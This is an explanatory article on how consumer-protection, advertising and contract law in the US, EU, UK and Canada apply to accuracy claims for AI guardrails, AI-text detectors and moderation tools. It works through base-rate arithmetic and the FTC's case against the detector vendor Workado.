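# How the law treats accuracy claims and disclaimers for AI safety products

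## What AI safety products do and how their errors are measured

An AI safety product is a tool that a company sells to prevent or detect harm, either inside an AI system or on an online service. Some of these tools check what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. Others estimate whether a machine wrote an essay, or search schoolchildren's messages for threats and signs of self-harm. Vendors tend to advertise them with a number, often an accuracy figure in the high nineties, and to qualify that number elsewhere, in a help page, a technical note or the terms of sale. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a single statute covering all such claims. Several bodies of law are relevant, and how they apply depends largely on what the number measures, which is often less clear than it seems.

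### Guardrails, detectors and moderation tools

A guardrail is software that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI model and blocks or changes whatever breaks a rule. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. A company building a chatbot sets its policies, and the guardrail checks each user's message and each reply against them. It can filter out hate speech, strip personal details from a call-centre summary, or keep a bank's assistant from giving investment advice. The buyers are businesses that offer AI applications to the public. AWS's product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, lists the money-transfer firm Remitly and the lift maker KONE as customers.

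A detector classifies an item, for example as AI-written, faked or a weapon. GPTZero, a company founded in January 2023, sells a detector of the same name for AI-written text. A user pastes in a document, and the tool estimates how much of it a language model wrote and highlights the suspect phrases. GPTZero says its users include more than 3,500 colleges, as well as publishers, recruiters and marketers.

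Moderation tools find harmful or illegal content on online services. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety sorts text and images into four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and gives each item a severity level of 0, 2, 4 or 6. The product's *Transparency Note* lists social networks, online shops, games, news sites and video platforms as intended users. Schools buy narrower tools, such as GoGuardian's Beacon, which analyses students' activity on school-issued devices, including searches, email and social media, and alerts staff to signs of suicide risk.

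These kinds of product overlap. For example, Azure AI Content Safety also screens the output of AI models, which makes it a guardrail for customers who use it that way.

### Who bears the errors

When a tool flags something harmless, the person flagged suffers the consequences, and that person is usually not the one who paid for the tool. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, gives examples from American schools that monitor pupils' accounts. In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring software Gaggle produced more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 triggered by homework. Students in one photography class had to explain themselves to the principal after their pictures were wrongly flagged for nudity. In Tennessee, a mother said her 13-year-old daughter spent a night in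 a cell after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke. Gaggle's chief executive responded that the software was meant to help schools step in before a problem reached the police, and that the school had not used it that way.

When a tool misses something harmful, the people who suffer are those who needed protection, such as a pupil whose message no counsellor reads or a child who is abused in a game's chat. These misses are harder to notice than false alarms, which leave a record and an aggrieved person. A missed message doesn't appear in the alert log, and often nobody learns of it until the harm has happened. Lawrence officials could say that Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, but they could not tell from the alerts alone how many it had missed. False alarms are also hard for outsiders to count. Lurye reports that vendors keep those rates closely held, and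 the Lawrence figures came out only through a public records request.

### One million messages

Suppose a tool screens 1,000,000 messages for signs of self-harm, and 1,000 of them contain such signs. The base rate, which is the share of examined items that are harmful, is 0.1%.

The tool catches 95% of the 1,000 harmful messages, so it finds 950 and misses 50. Its false negative rate, the share of harmful messages it misses, is 5%. It also wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless messages. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags, is therefore 1%. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the tool classifies correctly. It gets 950 harmful and 989,010 harmless messages right, or 989,960 out of 1,000,000, for an accuracy of about 99.0%.

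A vendor could truthfully advertise a product as "99% accurate" even when most of its alerts are false. If a school counsellor receives 10,940 alerts and 950 are real, only about 8.7% of the alerts are correct.

A tool that flagged nothing would be wrong about only the 1,000 real cases, so its accuracy would be 99.9%, higher than the product's own score. Accuracy weights every message equally, and nearly all the messages are harmless, so the figure depends almost entirely on how the tool handles harmless ones. If the product kept its 9,990 false alarms but missed all 1,000 real cases, its accuracy would still be 98.9%.

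Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct "precision". *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026), a paper on predicting rare events, sets out how it depends on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × catch rate) ÷ [(base rate × catch rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

With the numbers above, precision is 0.00095 ÷ (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 8.7%. As the base rate falls, the first term shrinks with it while the second barely changes, so precision falls towards zero even if the tool scores well on its other measures.

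This is the base-rate problem, and it explains how a tool can do very well in a test and badly in use. On a test set of 500 real cases and 500 harmless messages, the same tool catches 475 cases and raises five false alarms, so 99% of its flags are correct. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse, warns of this gap between balanced test sets and a moderator's daily queue. The vendor had stated in its documentation that the false positive rate on benign text was unquantified, and without that rate a buyer cannot calculate what share of flags will be correct in use.

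The example's invented base rate is, if anything, too high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, about 4.5% of the example tool's flags would be correct. OpenAI also found that around 0.15% of each week's users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, so the base rate depends partly on whether one counts messages or users.

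Medicine has had the same difficulty with a harder task, predicting who will later harm themselves. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of algorithms that mostly used health records. The algorithms correctly cleared 91% to 95% of the people who did not go on to harm themselves, but only 6% to 17% of their high-risk labels were correct. The review also compared how one hypothetical algorithm would perform in different populations. About 0.1% of its suicide warnings would be correct in the general public, compared with 66% of its warnings of repeat self-harm among patients whom a hospital had just treated for self-harm. Spittal and colleagues suspect that some of the high figures in this literature come from samples with equal numbers of cases and controls.

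A tool with low precision can still be useful. The example tool cuts a million messages to about 11,000, and a flagged message is 87 times as likely to be real as one picked at random. Using the tool may be well worthwhile if each flag takes a trained person a minute to read, but not if each flag sends a police officer to a child's home. According to GoGuardian's documentation, designated school staff always judge whether a Beacon alert needs intervention.

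Precision is also easy to confuse with the false positive rate. The Lawrence figure, almost two-thirds, is a share of alerts. Calculating Gaggle's false positive rate would require knowing how many harmless items the software had scanned, and the rate would probably be tiny. A vendor could correctly quote "under 1%" and a parent "two-thirds" about the same tool in the same school.

### Moving the threshold

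Most of these tools do not produce a plain yes or no. They compute a score, and flag the items whose score passes a threshold. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief on AI-text detectors, describes the consequence: raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. Lowering it does the reverse. The self-harm tool might behave like this at three settings, with the first and third rows as invented as the second:

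| Threshold | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Share of flags correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 200 | 999 | 44.5% | 99.9% |
| Middle (the original example) | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 99.0% |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 95.0% |

Among these settings, those that find more real cases have lower accuracy, so a vendor who tuned the product to maximise its advertised accuracy would make it miss more people.

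The right setting depends on how the product is used. Microsoft gives the example of a children's game, where the operator might flag milder content than it would in a game for adults. Pangram, another seller of AI-text detectors, contrasts its detector with a cancer test in *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. Missing a cancer is worse than ordering a needless follow-up, but Pangram thinks falsely accusing someone of using AI is worse than failing to detect AI use, and gives priority to avoiding false accusations.

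A vendor's figure describes the tool only at the threshold the vendor tested, and customers can often change that threshold. Microsoft's current guidance tells them to try different levels when they meet errors. Summary scores that combine both errors do not solve this problem. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compared its guardrail model with rivals by setting each model's threshold to flag no more than 5% of safe items. The Iris model caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while a DeepSeek model with nearly the same F1 score (a common measure that combines precision with the catch rate) caught 46.6%. Even a 5% limit permits 49,950 false alarms on the million messages in the table (bottom row).

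Some documentation gives no error rate at any setting. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists a score of 0.826 for its free moderation model on messages that express an intent to self-harm. That score is the model's precision on a particular test set, averaged over all possible thresholds. It is a reasonable way to compare models, but a developer cannot use it to work out how many users the model will wrongly flag or miss.

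### What vendors now claim

AWS advertises that its guardrail identifies correct model responses "with up to 99% accuracy" and helps customers block "up to 88% of harmful multi modal content", meaning text and images. The second figure is a catch rate, which doesn't account for how the product handles harmless content. AWS's news post *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities* instead says the product detects such content "with up to 88% accuracy", which is a different measurement. Neither 88% claim comes with a false positive rate, and "up to" gives the best case without indicating how often a customer will get it.

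GPTZero's headline claim on its site is 99.9% accuracy. Further down, the company puts its false negative rate under 2% and its false positive rate under 1%. A detector that missed 2% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones would have an accuracy between 98% and 99%. To reach 99.9% on equal numbers of AI and human texts, the two error rates would have to add up to 0.2%. The claims can all be true at once, but a college would be unwise to plan around the 99.9% figure.

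On the same page, GPTZero writes, "Results should not be used to punish or as the final verdict." Its help page on limitations, updated in October 2026, adds that accuracy is better for text resembling the training data, most of which is English prose by adults. Many people whose work the tool checks are neither adults nor native English speakers, though GPTZero says it has trained the model to reduce false positives on second-language writing to 1%.

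Microsoft, by contrast, declines to give a general accuracy figure. It says in its note that "there's no universally applicable estimate of accuracy" because the product has so many uses, and that customers should measure both error rates on their own data. This is statistically sound, but it leaves the buyer with no number to hold Microsoft to.

Some accuracy claims include both a detection rate and a false positive rate. According to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*, Pangram reported in July 2026 that its latest model catches 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.0041% of human text, on the company's own benchmarks. With both rates and an estimate of how much of the text being checked is AI-written, a buyer can estimate how often a flag will be correct. False positive rates can also differ between whole documents and single sentences. Annie Chechitelli,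 chief product officer of the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin, gave a rate below 1% for whole documents (those the tool scores as at least 20% AI-written) and around 4% for single sentences.

The kind of text also affects error rates. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors as they stood in June 2026. One of them, GPTZero, flagged none of 495 human passages and missed two of 297 that AI models had written from a simple prompt. Both error rates are well within the advertised limits. When the models imitated a particular author's style, GPTZero missed 32 of 297, or 11%.

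Four bodies of law may apply to claims like these. Advertising and consumer law requires vendors to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, relied on that rule against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as "98 percent" accurate. Contract law determines whether an accuracy figure is a promise to the buyer and how far a disclaimer can limit that promise. AI and platform regulation, chiefly in the EU, requires some companies to state accuracy or error rates. The EU AI Act uses "accuracy" more broadly, to mean how well a system does its task. Product liability law may allow someone injured by a defective tool to seek compensation, even if they never bought it or read its advertising.

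## Working out what a claim promises

A regulator or court has to decide what an accuracy claim means before it can decide whether the claim is true. Suppose a vendor advertises that its guardrail "blocks 99% of harmful prompts". The vendor may mean that it blocked 99% of one list of prompts in one test. A customer is more likely to think of the prompts that people will type into the customer's own chatbot, and regulators and courts usually go by the customer's understanding.

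In the United States, the main rule is section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), a letter to a congressional committee, explains how the agency recognises deception. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to show that the claim actually fooled anyone. According to an outline from NYIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, the FTC need not prove injury either, and a federal appeals court cited the policy statement with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992).

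The FTC still relies on this test for AI. In July 2026 it proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, aimed mainly at companies that deliberately steer a model away from correct answers without telling users. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) notes that the proposal is not a rule and creates no new duties. According to DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026), the FTC accepts in the proposal that wrong outputs do not necessarily break the law, but thinks a company may deceive its customers by misrepresenting how likely such outputs are.

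### Reading the sentence step by step

Under the FTC's policy on food advertising, the first step is to identify what the advertisement represents, both expressly and by implication. A vendor that advertises "Blocks 99% of harmful prompts" expressly promises a 99% catch rate, which means a false negative rate of 1%, but promises nothing about harmless prompts. If the vendor's own tests had shown a catch rate of 95%, the express claim would be false and there would be little need to look for implied claims.

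Implied claims are harder to identify. The FTC looks for them in the advertisement as a whole, including which phrases appear next to each other. Listerine's label, for example, had the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" immediately before a line about colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that together they implied the mouthwash could cure or prevent colds. A guardrail vendor who puts "blocks 99% of harmful prompts" directly above "keep your students safe" similarly risks implying that the product makes students safer, which a test on prompts doesn't show.

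Even on its own, the sentence probably implies that the tool will block about 99% of harmful prompts in ordinary use, including those disguised to get past it. Suppose it blocks 99% of plainly worded harmful prompts but only 60% of disguised ones, and the vendor tested only the plain kind. A customer receives 10,000 harmful prompts, of which 2,000 are disguised. The tool blocks 7,920 plain ones and 1,200 disguised ones, or 91.2% of the total. The customer expected 100 misses and gets 880. Replying that the 99% came from a real test would not help the vendor much. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one.

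The sentence can also mislead by omission. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would block 100% of the harmful ones and be useless. If the vendor reached 99% by setting the threshold so low that the tool also blocks a fifth of harmless prompts, the claim is literally true but a half-truth. The FTC treats a half-truth as deceptive if it creates a reasonable but false expectation that the vendor does not correct. It also regards offering a product for sale as an implied statement that the product is fit for its purpose, and a chatbot that refuses a fifth of harmless questions arguably is not.

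But the FTC does not consider every omission deceptive, even when the missing fact would help buyers. A vendor whose tool wrongly blocks very few harmless prompts can probably leave the figure out. For home insulation, the FTC has gone further with a rule that sets the test method and requires sellers to disclose the result in their advertising. It based that requirement on its separate power over unfair practices, reasoning that buyers could not protect themselves without a standard measurement. Buyers of guardrails are in much the same position, but the FTC has made no such rule for them.

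A precise figure also suggests that someone measured it. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, the FTC found that many advertisements conveyed that science had proved the product superior, although they generally did not use the word "established". The FTC also holds that most objective claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them, which is why advertisers must hold evidence. An advertisement can also misdescribe a real test. The microwave oven maker Litton ran a headline about a survey of service technicians that gave a false impression of who had taken part, because the survey covered only agencies that Litton had authorised. A guardrail vendor would do something similar if it wrote "99% of harmful prompts" after testing only English prompts about weapons.

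When the implied meaning is not obvious from the advertisement itself, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, expert opinion or a "copy test", in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they took it to mean. The FTC once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The point about disguised prompts might need such evidence, because some buyers may well assume that no filter stops a determined attacker.

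What a claim promises therefore depends largely on who the buyers are. The FTC disregards outlandish misreadings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a claim can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable people. If an advertisement targets a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond, so it would judge an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know. Security engineers know that a catch rate depends on the test set, so a vendor is fairly safe giving them the figure in a technical paper that also describes the test. But a head teacher who sees the same figure on a homepage has no particular reason to think about test sets.

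The last step, materiality, should rarely help the vendor. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business wouldn't advertise something buyers didn't care about. The vendor can try to rebut this presumption with evidence, but would struggle to argue that customers of a safety product don't care whether it works. In an older case about a remedy for tiredness, the FTC found it material that the product helped only the small minority of sufferers who lacked iron. That reasoning would apply easily to a guardrail that works on only one or two kinds of harmful prompt.

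In choosing which cases to bring, the FTC says it will look closely before acting against claims about inexpensive products that people buy often and can easily judge, because sellers who depend on repeat purchases have little incentive to lie. Guardrails are nearly the opposite kind of product, since customers seldom learn what the tool missed and may keep paying for it for years.

### When the buyer is a business

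Most buyers of guardrails and moderation tools are companies or institutions such as schools, so it matters whether they count as consumers. Section 5 does not define the word. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008), small businesses, religious organisations and other non-profits had leased telecommunications equipment on a promise of "dramatic savings". The finance company IFC Credit argued that only individuals who buy for personal or household use are consumers. Jeffrey Cole, a federal magistrate judge in Illinois, held that the lessees were consumers too. A later decision, reproduced by the law firm Severson & Werson, relied on this ruling to reject the same argument from a company collecting commercial debts.

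The FTC has used this power often against sellers of AI. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases since 2024 over false or exaggerated claims about AI. Seven of the last eight concerned marketing to other businesses. In the latest of these thirteen cases, from May 2026, Cox Media Group and two smaller firms allegedly told small businesses that an AI service called "Active Listening" could pick up conversations from smart devices and use them to target advertisements. According to the FTC, the tool did not exist, and the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders requiring the three firms to pay $930,000 in total.

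It is less clear how large a customer can be and still rely on this protection. Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers* says the FTC's long-standing position covers small and medium-sized businesses. It adds that only a handful of district courts have considered a challenge to that position, and all seem to have sided with the FTC. A multinational bank might also qualify, but it has engineers who can test a guardrail before buying it, so the FTC would find it harder to argue that a headline figure was likely to mislead them.

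### The same sentence in the EU and the UK

In Europe, the applicable law depends on whether the buyer is a consumer. A parent who buys the guardrail for a chatbot that the family uses at home is a consumer, while an online shop that buys it for its customer-service assistant is not. The main rules are as follows.

| | The parent | The online shop |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Section 5 of the FTC Act | Section 5 of the FTC Act, at least if the shop is small or medium-sized |
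| European Union | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Directive 2006/114/EC, plus any stricter national rules |
| United Kingdom | Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 |

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (*Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2005) sets out what member states' national laws must achieve, so an actual case would be brought under, say, French or Polish law. Under the directive, a claim is misleading if it contains false information, or if its presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though the facts are correct. In either case, it must also be likely to lead the consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This is close to the American standard. A true result from an unrepresentative test would again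 be vulnerable, because the parent would expect the tool to do as well at home.

The online shop has to rely on the European Union's *Directive 2006/114/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), which protects traders. Advertising is misleading under it if it is likely to deceive the people it reaches and so affect their economic behaviour, or if its deceptiveness is likely to injure a competitor. Courts and authorities must consider any information in the advertisement about a product's expected results and about "the results and material features of tests". "Blocks 99% of harmful prompts" is plausibly both a test result and a prediction. A court could reasonably regard the choice of test prompts as a material feature of the test.

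Courts or authorities can order the advertiser to stop without proof that anyone lost money or that the advertiser was careless. They can also demand evidence for a factual claim. Each country decides who may bring a case, and since the directive is meant to serve competitors as well as customers, a rival guardrail vendor may be among them. A rival has the skill and a commercial reason to test the product. The directive sets only a minimum level of protection against misleading advertising, so a shop may be better protected in one member state than in another.

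The UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has governed consumer marketing since 6 April 2025. It defines a consumer as an individual acting wholly or mainly outside their business, which includes the parent but not the shop. As in the EU, true information can still be misleading. The Act also prohibits leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. This gives the parent a fairly direct argument about false alarms, because someone choosing a filter for a child's chatbot needs to know if it will block a fifth of ordinary homework questions. Local authorities and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforce these rules, and Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the CMA can itself impose fines of up to £300,000 or 10% of global turnover, whichever is higher.

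A vendor that sells only to businesses can still fall under the Act. The CMA's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices*, gives the example of a company that supplies waterproof clothing to shops and tells them how much recycled material the clothing contains. The shops market themselves to consumers as eco-friendly, so the supplier's statements must be accurate under the consumer rules even though it never deals with consumers. A company that sells mattresses to hotels is outside those rules if nobody makes claims about the mattresses to guests. A guardrail vendor could be in either position, but it looks more like the clothing supplier if the maker of a children's app repeats the 99% figure to parents.

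### Vague praise and measurable facts

The FTC generally ignores "puffing", meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and in one case it described puffing as the kind of statement nobody would expect to be documented. The EU's consumer directive likewise accepts exaggerated statements that are not meant literally. "Industry-leading protection" would often pass as puffing, but Workado's "98 percent" could not, because a reader would expect a test behind it.

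Context can turn praise into a factual claim. The seller of a television antenna argued that "electronic miracle" was puffery, but the FTC found that, alongside the seller's other inflated claims, the phrase would make buyers more ready to believe the antenna was better than others. "Industry-leading" would be hard to defend as puffery if it appeared above a bar chart of rivals' catch rates. In the EU, Directive 2006/114/EC would also treat the chart as comparative advertising, which must objectively compare features that are material, relevant, verifiable and representative. A catch rate would at least fail to be representative if the vendor chose the test prompts because its own product handled them well.

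A claim doesn't need a number to be factual. "Active Listening" falsely described what a service did. The FTC also acted against Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, over claims about what its scanners could detect.

Still, a claim without a number is usually harder to attack. A regulator can check "blocks 99% of harmful prompts" by asking for the vendor's results or running a test. Before it can check "industry-leading protection", it must show that reasonable buyers take the phrase as a statement of fact, perhaps by commissioning a survey, and then establish which fact. The phrase could mean a higher catch rate than every rival's, fewer false alarms, or simply that many large companies use the product. The FTC may also have to prove that the implied claim matters to buyers, which it presumes for express claims but not for every implied one. A vendor that publishes both of its error rates,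 as Pangram did, therefore takes on more legal risk than a competitor that makes only claims without numbers.

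## Testing a tool well enough to support the claim

Once it is clear what a claim promises, the vendor needs evidence that the product delivers it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation.

### The reasonable basis rule

An advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a product claim before making it. The FTC established this rule in July 1972, in a case about Un-Burn, a product that Pfizer advertised as stopping the pain of sunburn. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In re Pfizer, Inc*, the FTC argued that the advertisements implied scientific support that Pfizer did not have. The law journal note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains that the rule applies even if the claim is true and the product works. A vendor that guesses that its guardrail blocks 99% of harmful prompts and advertises that figure has therefore broken the law, even if the figure is correct.

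In a policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) reasoned that buyers would rely less on a factual claim if they knew the seller had no good grounds for it. Under the statement, later evidence does not undo a violation, but it can affect the FTC's response. If tests done after the advertisement prove the claim true, the FTC thinks bringing a case is often inappropriate, and it may issue a narrower order in a case already under way. But it will not wait while a company runs tests it should have run earlier.

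A seller that mentions a particular kind of evidence in an advertisement must have that evidence. The FTC gives the example of "Two out of three doctors recommend ABC Pain Reliever", which the seller needs a reliable survey to support. Likewise, a vendor that claims "99% in independent tests" needs independent tests with that result.

If the advertisement suggests no particular level of proof, the FTC weighs six factors: the type of claim, the product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of obtaining evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. Lawyers call these the Pfizer factors, although the 1972 list was slightly different. It also included how much consumers rely on the claim, according to an outline by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2011). Hobbs, an FTC attorney who helped draft the Pfizer decision, described the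 factors as a sliding scale.

Suppose the vendor of the self-harm tool in the million-message example advertises that it catches 95% of messages showing signs of self-harm. If that is false, a school may leave a child without help because staff trusted the tool, so the FTC would probably want strong evidence. Cost is a weak excuse for not testing, because running software over a few thousand messages costs little compared with what a drug trial can cost, and most of the money would go on paying trained people to label the messages. The benefit of true claims counts in the vendor's favour, since sellers of good products might stop publishing useful figures if the FTC demanded too much proof.

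In orders against particular companies, the FTC often calls the required proof "competent and reliable evidence". Its order against Workado defines this as tests, studies or other evidence that draws on professional expertise. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. If professionals would expect scientific evidence, the company must have it. A company that claims an accuracy percentage almost certainly needs a test, because expert opinion alone cannot establish that a tool is right 98% of the time rather than 90%.

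The definition leaves much unsettled for AI products. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought standards for AI performance claims were still developing but would likely require information about how a company had trained and tested its model.

### Canada's "adequate and proper test"

Canadian law is stricter in one respect, because it requires a test. Under section 74.01(1)(b) of the Competition Act, a company may not make a claim to the public about a product's performance unless it has already done an "adequate and proper test" that supports the claim. The wording has hardly changed since 1935. Once the Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, shows that a company made such a claim to promote a product, the company has to prove that its testing was good enough.

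The Competition Bureau's *The Deceptive Marketing Practices Digest* (2016) lists several substitutes for testing that courts have refused to accept, including technical manuals, customers' stories, long use of the product, and studies of similar products. A company's own belief in its technology does not count either. In *Environmental claims and the Competition Act* (2025), the Bureau gives the example of a fuel additive company that copies a rival's laboratory-tested claim because the two products have similar ingredients. The Bureau would likely object. A guardrail vendor that quoted another company's test of a similar model would have the same problem.

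The test must also resemble real use. The Competition Bureau gives the example of a company that tested a heat pump only in Southern Ontario, where winters are fairly mild, and then advertised a specific energy saving for everyone. The test may have been sound for Southern Ontario, but it didn't support the claim for customers in colder places.

How rigorous the test must be depends on the claim. The Competition Tribunal set a higher standard for Imperial Brush, which claimed that its fireplace products helped prevent chimney fires, because the claims concerned safety. A vendor that says its tool protects children should probably expect similar treatment. Canadian courts require results that show more than chance or a one-time effect, but they don't require absolute certainty or the standard of a peer-reviewed journal.

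A Canadian case about mobile phones shows the difference from American practice most clearly. Rogers, a telecoms company, advertised that its Chatr service had "fewer dropped calls" than new competitors in several cities. It had not tested this in advance, and argued that technical facts about its network made the claim a safe inference. Later testing confirmed the claim. According to York University's *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Chatr Wireless Inc* (2014), the court still imposed a C$500,000 penalty because Rogers could have tested first and chose not to. The head of the Competition Bureau had asked for C$5 million to C$7 million, and the court set a much lower amount partly because the claim had turned out to be true. On the same facts, the FTC might well have chosen not to bring a case.

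### The Workado case

The FTC brought a case against Workado, a vendor whose test result was real but came from the wrong kind of text. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold tools for producing marketing copy. Its AI Content Detector coloured each sentence of a pasted text red, orange or green according to how machine-written it seemed. Occasional use was free, and for about a year from September 2023 the company also offered unlimited use for $49 a month. It told marketers they could use the detector to find "robotic" sentences in their own copy and rewrite them.

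Workado's website claimed that its detector could tell human from AI text with 98.3% accuracy, including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that the company had trained it on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had done no training itself and had taken a free model from the internet that two students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic text.

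The students, Nicolai Sivesind and Andreas Winje, had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts, Wikipedia entries, or text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. Their page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, lists an accuracy of 98.2% on academic abstracts. They also published results for non-academic text, on which the model did far worse. Workado used the academic figure and ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy its customers submitted.

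Most people remember the 53% figure from the case. The FTC described it as the accuracy rate on "general-purpose content" when it announced the proposed settlement in April 2025. More precisely, according to the complaint, the model correctly identified 53.2% of AI-written passages in non-academic text. This is a catch rate, measured only on AI text. The advertised 98.3% was an accuracy figure for human and AI text together, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the fall in accuracy.

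The complaint contains a better comparison, the developers' best accuracy of 74.5% on a mix of human and AI non-academic text. Both of the model's error rates can be calculated from the published numbers if each test had equal amounts of human and AI text and the 74.5% and the 53.2% came from the same test. The academic figures fit the first assumption closely, but the second is only a guess.

| | Academic abstracts | Non-academic text |
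|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 74.5% at best |
| AI text caught | 99.7% | 53.2% |
| Human text wrongly flagged (calculated) | about 3.3% | about 4.2% |

If those assumptions hold, the model classified human writing about as accurately in both settings, and nearly all of its extra errors on ordinary text were missed AI passages. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair for AI text but too harsh for the tool as a whole, because a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of the human text as AI.

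None of this justifies Workado's claim. At 74.5% accuracy, the tool would make 25.5 errors in every 100 texts, compared with the 1.7 implied by Workado's advertisement. The 53% figure was also more relevant to marketers checking whether a detector would recognise their AI-written copy, because it meant the tool would mistake almost half of that copy for human writing.

### What the order requires

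The FTC finalised its order on 21 August 2025, after a 3–0 vote. It is a consent order, so Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Workado paid nothing, but Crowell & Moring noted that each future violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

The main provision of the FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits Workado from making any claim about how well its products detect AI-made or AI-altered content unless the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it. The provision covers image detectors as well as text detectors. The evidence must be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness, and Workado must have it each time it makes the claim. The evidence must also support the claim when weighed against all other relevant and reliable evidence. The 98.3% figure would have failed that last condition, because the developers had published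 unfavourable results alongside the favourable ones.

The order also sets out which test records Workado must keep. They include:

- the test protocol and the reasons for choosing its methods and measures;
- the test data, where the data came from, and how much of each class it contained;
- how Workado processed the test data, and how this differed from the processing of the training data;
- what it did to stop training data from leaking into the test;
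- why the test data suited the product's expected uses;
- the statistical analysis, including preliminary versions and tables that set the tool's answers against the correct ones.

Another provision requires Workado to keep any evidence that contradicts a claim, such as unfavourable tests and customer complaints, for five years after it last makes that claim.

Workado had 180 days to email everyone who had subscribed to the detector. The FTC wrote the email, in which Workado tells customers that the agency found no proof behind the 98% figure and that the company has stopped using it. The remaining terms help the FTC check compliance. Workado must give the order to its managers and relevant staff and collect signed receipts. It must file sworn compliance reports one year after the order and annually for three more years, and report changes such as a merger or bankruptcy within 14 days. For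 ten years it must create business records, including accounts, personnel details and copies of its advertisements, and it must keep each record for five years. It must answer the FTC's written requests within ten days and let the agency interview anyone connected with the company who agrees. FTC staff may pose as customers. The order normally lasts 20 years.

The FTC's official summary of the order, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), describes one further duty that the final order does not contain. According to the summary, published in May 2025 for public comment, Workado would have to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. This duty was already missing from the version of the order proposed that April, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). Both versions of the order still refer to a provision titled "Public Statement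 Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", so the drafters probably deleted the provision and overlooked the reference.

The FTC can demand to see Workado's test records, but the order gives customers no right to see what supports the accuracy claims on the company's website. During the comment period, two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked for independent testing of the detector. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also wanted the tool's efficacy disclosed on Workado's website. The FTC declined, replying that the existing terms were adequate.

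### Designing a test that fits the claim

The order binds only Workado, but its list of records is a fairly good guide to what the FTC would look for in anyone else's test. The following procedure draws on that list, the Canadian criteria and some ordinary statistics.

The vendor first defines the task. For the self-harm tool, it has to decide whether the tool classifies single messages or whole conversations, and whether a joke or a homework essay about suicide counts as a sign of self-harm. It should write these rules down before the test, because otherwise it could decide afterward that the tool's doubtful flags were correct. Trained people then label each item without seeing the tool's answer. Preferably, two people label each item and a third settles disagreements.

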